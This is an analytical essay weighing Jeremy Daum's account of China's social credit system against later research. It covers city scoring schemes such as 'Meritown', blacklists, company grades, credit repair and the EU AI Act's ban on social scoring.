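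When The China Project asked Daum in 2022 why a single score would not be useful, he used restaurant hygiene grades as an example. A customer who sees an "A" in the window wants to know that the food is safe. In the podcast version, he described a single score under which an "A" could mean that seven people got food poisoning last week but the chef visits his grandmother a lot. Regulators and banks also want information relevant to their decisions, so Daum had trouble imagining a universal score with serious consequences.

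Daum blames much of the confusion on Sesame Credit. Many reporters took this private scheme, run by Alibaba's financial affiliate, for a government pilot. The central bank had let eight companies look for ways to predict whether people with no borrowing history would repay a loan. Sesame Credit, which Daum called "a loyalty or rewards program with amazing swagger", mostly measured how much people bought on Alibaba's sites and how often they used its payment app.

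Cheung and Chen (2021), in *From Datafication to Data State*, confirm that the eight firms failed to get licences from the central bank, partly because the bank saw conflicts of interest. But the firms stayed in the business. Each owns 8% of Baihang Credit, a company the bank later licensed.

The best independent support for Daum's overall reading is *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a German research institute that specializes in China. MERICS found no unified score and no plan for one. It found that the system mainly targeted companies and dealt with individuals largely over unpaid debts. DigiChina's *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* also agrees with Daum, but it thanks him for his help, so it is a weaker check. In April 2025, Table.Media's *Social Credit System* reported that there was still no comprehensive score, and that citizens were no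 better protected from state control.

### The cities that did score people

Daum's account holds up worst on the cities that gave their residents scores. In 2018 he said these schemes never attached real punishments to low scores and never punished anything that wasn't already a breach of a law or legal obligation. He saw them as propaganda, much like the older awards for model workers. His main example was Shanghai, where the scoring app was voluntary and the city's regulation on social credit didn't mention it.

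Daum seems to have been roughly right about most cities. Cheung and Chen, who are much more critical of the system, report scoring schemes in at least 21 cities by May 2019. They say most offered modest benefits for high scores and rarely set out punishments for low ones. They suggest the reason was public resistance in 2010 to a scheme in Suining County that had penalized people with low scores.

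One exception is a city of a million people that Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call "Meritown". SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, summarizes their 2024 study of the city. They analysed its 2019 scoring rules and 45 other policy documents, then spent time in three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points. The rules list 124 ways to gain points and 265 ways to lose them, and they sort people into eight grades from AAA to D. People at the top get perks such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor those at the bottom. Existing law did not cover about a third of the offences. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal but unwelcome to officials. A person could cancel the penalty for abusing a family member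 with 300 hours of volunteering.

Both parts of Daum's claim are wrong for Meritown. Police monitoring is a real consequence, and the city deducted points for things people had a legal right to do. The city's rules came out after his 2018 podcast, but in 2022 he was still saying that the scores had no consequences. Meritown is also hard to reconcile with MERICS's finding that cities had either ended such schemes or made them voluntary.

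Meritown is an extreme case. Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had local social credit systems, according to SCCEI, and Meritown's system tracked the widest range of behaviour. But it was also officially a national model, so it was more than one mayor's project.

In its action plan for 2024–25, which the legal scholar Backer (2024) reproduced in Chinese, the central government still encouraged local governments to use "credit scores" to reward people in areas such as health care, childcare and travel. These rewards are closer to what Daum described than to Meritown's penalties.

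### How dangerous the blacklists are

Daum described social credit as "pretty mundane regulatory law". Cheung and Chen looked at many of the same documents and were far more worried. They warned that China could become a "data state", in which the government monitors, evaluates and controls people through data and leaves them little room to resist.

Their strongest evidence concerns disproportionate punishment. Officials can ban people from high-speed trains for refusing to pay a court-ordered debt, but also for smoking on a train. Someone who lies about being related to their spouse when registering a marriage can lose access to a favourable customs status for their business. The courts' agreement with other agencies bars defaulters' children from expensive private schools. An agency that adds a punishment can rely on the first agency's blacklist without looking into the facts again.

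Daum had raised some of the same problems in 2018. He feared that agencies would add penalties to those already set by law. He also objected that the courts' list treats someone who won't make a formal apology like a company that won't compensate children it has poisoned. He worried about the loss of anonymity and pointed out that efficient enforcement makes an unjust law on speech or religion worse. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the word "mundane" suggests, and is mostly about whether these problems are faults in law enforcement or early signs of a new kind of state.

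Cheung and Chen probably overestimated how well the system worked. They describe an almost seamless link between a blacklisting and the punishments that follow. But MERICS found that only 10% to 25% of the records from various industry blacklists reached the central databases, and it called social credit the least digitized of China's monitoring programmes. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates much of the system, still complained of inconsistent rules and insufficient data sharing, according to China's State Council. The government is trying to fix these problems, so poor data sharing won't protect people for ever.

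The government has also tried to limit the punishments. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* (2021), Daum discussed draft lists of the data that agencies could collect and the penalties they could impose, and stressed that every item needed a legal basis. The 2026 version has 13 categories of information and 14 kinds of penalty, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). This supports Daum's view of what the central government intends, but Meritown is a reason to doubt that every local government will stay within the lists.

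Remedies are still weak. In 2018 Daum said that people could challenge a penalty through administrative review or the courts "in theory", but accepted that his audience might not trust those routes. New measures on "credit repair" took effect on 1 April 2026. The Chinese text gives people and companies the right to apply for a bad record to be removed once they have put things right. According to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, minor records stay public for up to three months and serious ones for between one and three years. Nobody can apply before the minimum period ends. The official website forwards the application to the authority that made the record, and a reply is due within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases.

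This is useful for a company that broke a rule and paid the fine, but much less so for someone who did nothing wrong or whose conduct should never have been an offence.

### Grades for companies

The most serious challenge to the restaurant argument came in March 2026. Backer (2026), in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, gives the Chinese text and an English translation of a State Council plan to grade companies from A to D on legal compliance. The NDRC produces an overall grade, which each regulator must count towards the company's grade in its own industry. A company with an overall D cannot get an A from any regulator.

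This is close to the general-purpose grade that Daum thought regulators would have little use for. In *Untrustworthy*, he wrote that unless a company was blacklisted, a poor record in food safety would affect it only in food safety. Under the plan, a company's overall grade can affect how often other regulators inspect it and whether it gets subsidies. The plan also encourages banks to use the grades when they set interest rates, which weakens the distinction he drew between financial credit and regulation.

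Daum partly allowed for this in 2022, when he said a company's record elsewhere might show a general willingness to follow rules. The grades also apply to companies and measure legal compliance, so they are still far from a score for every citizen.

The plan contains some protections. Officials may not use the grades to cut companies off from public services they are legally entitled to, and ministries must remove unauthorized local company ratings by the end of 2026. But a company that disputes its grade has to complain to the department that gave it.

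### Whether the texts show what the state does

An obvious objection to Daum's method is that legal texts don't bind the Party and show only what officials were willing to publish. Xinjiang is the strongest example, because the mass detentions there began before any published rule allowed them.

Daum replies that the government wants to keep a "fig leaf of legality", so critics who could cite Chinese law against the detentions asked more precise questions and sometimes got answers.

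It is hard to tell whether legal criticism caused the change. A government that rewrites its rules after the fact clearly cares about looking lawful, but foreign governments and journalists were also putting pressure on China. The new rules freed no one, and they gave officials a better excuse for what they were already doing.

Social credit is a better test because there is more evidence about practice. Daum correctly concluded from the documents that there was no national citizen score, which was the largest question. He was wrong about local schemes partly because he relied on Shanghai's regulation, which was a poor guide to Meritown's 2019 rules. Much of the evidence against him comes from those rules, which are also a legal text, and someone who had read them closely would have known that the city penalized petitioners.

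Some uses of social credit didn't appear in any official text. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. Practice can also fall short of the documents, as it did with data sharing. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation on social credit, concludes that the Party's vision often clashed with the reality of carrying it out. Both alarming and reassuring accounts of Chinese policy often overlook this gap and treat an official plan as a description of what exists.

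Daum's best results come from reading the documents sceptically. The action plan for 2024–25 called for faster progress on a national social credit law, but Daum, whom Backer quotes, read "between the lines" that the NDRC did not expect it to pass quickly. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as not enacted in January 2026.

### Social scoring in AI law

The story that China scores its citizens may have influenced law outside China. Daum said in 2022 that he had heard the people planning the EU's rules on AI were sure they wanted to ban autonomous weapons and citizen scores like China's. Article 5 of the EU AI Act does ban social scoring, and the ban has applied since February 2025, but the Act doesn't apply to military systems. The Act doesn't name China, so its text doesn't show where the idea for the ban came from.

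The ban covers AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The second condition describes China's joint punishments fairly well, and Daum agrees that those punishments are real. But a blacklist that officials compile by hand would probably fall outside the Act, because it isn't an AI system.

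Daum also mentioned a UN document on AI ethics, almost certainly the recommendation that UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted in November 2021. It says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Daum explained China's support by saying that China doesn't see itself as scoring its citizens. This is plausible, but China also accepted the statement about mass surveillance, which it does carry out. The recommendation isn't binding, so China gave up very little by supporting it.

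### Daum on technology and regulation

In the same interview with The China Project, Daum said that American and Chinese colleagues used to ask him what the US could learn from Chinese law, and that he sometimes struggled to answer. He said technology had made the question easier, because China was acting early to regulate algorithms, personal data and facial recognition, while the US let companies push the limits and set rules afterwards. He accepted that the Party wanted to rein in the technology companies, but he thought it also really wanted to protect privacy.

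Daum wants other countries to examine Chinese law rather than copy it, and to explain why if they disagree with it. His example was false information online. China still has the problem despite heavy censorship and punishments for spreading rumours, so he doubted that censorship would solve it elsewhere. The warning is reasonable, though the example doesn't show how much false information China would have had without censorship.

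Daum dislikes the term "techno-authoritarianism" because it confuses authoritarian governments' use of technology with the fear that technology itself will control people. He thinks the persecution in Xinjiang is fundamentally about ethnic hatred and would continue without the cameras. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, has published the more wary view that the Party wants a much more comprehensive social credit system, one that could monitor everyday social and economic activity and use the data to shape how people behave. This could be true even if Daum's reading of today's rules is entirely correct.
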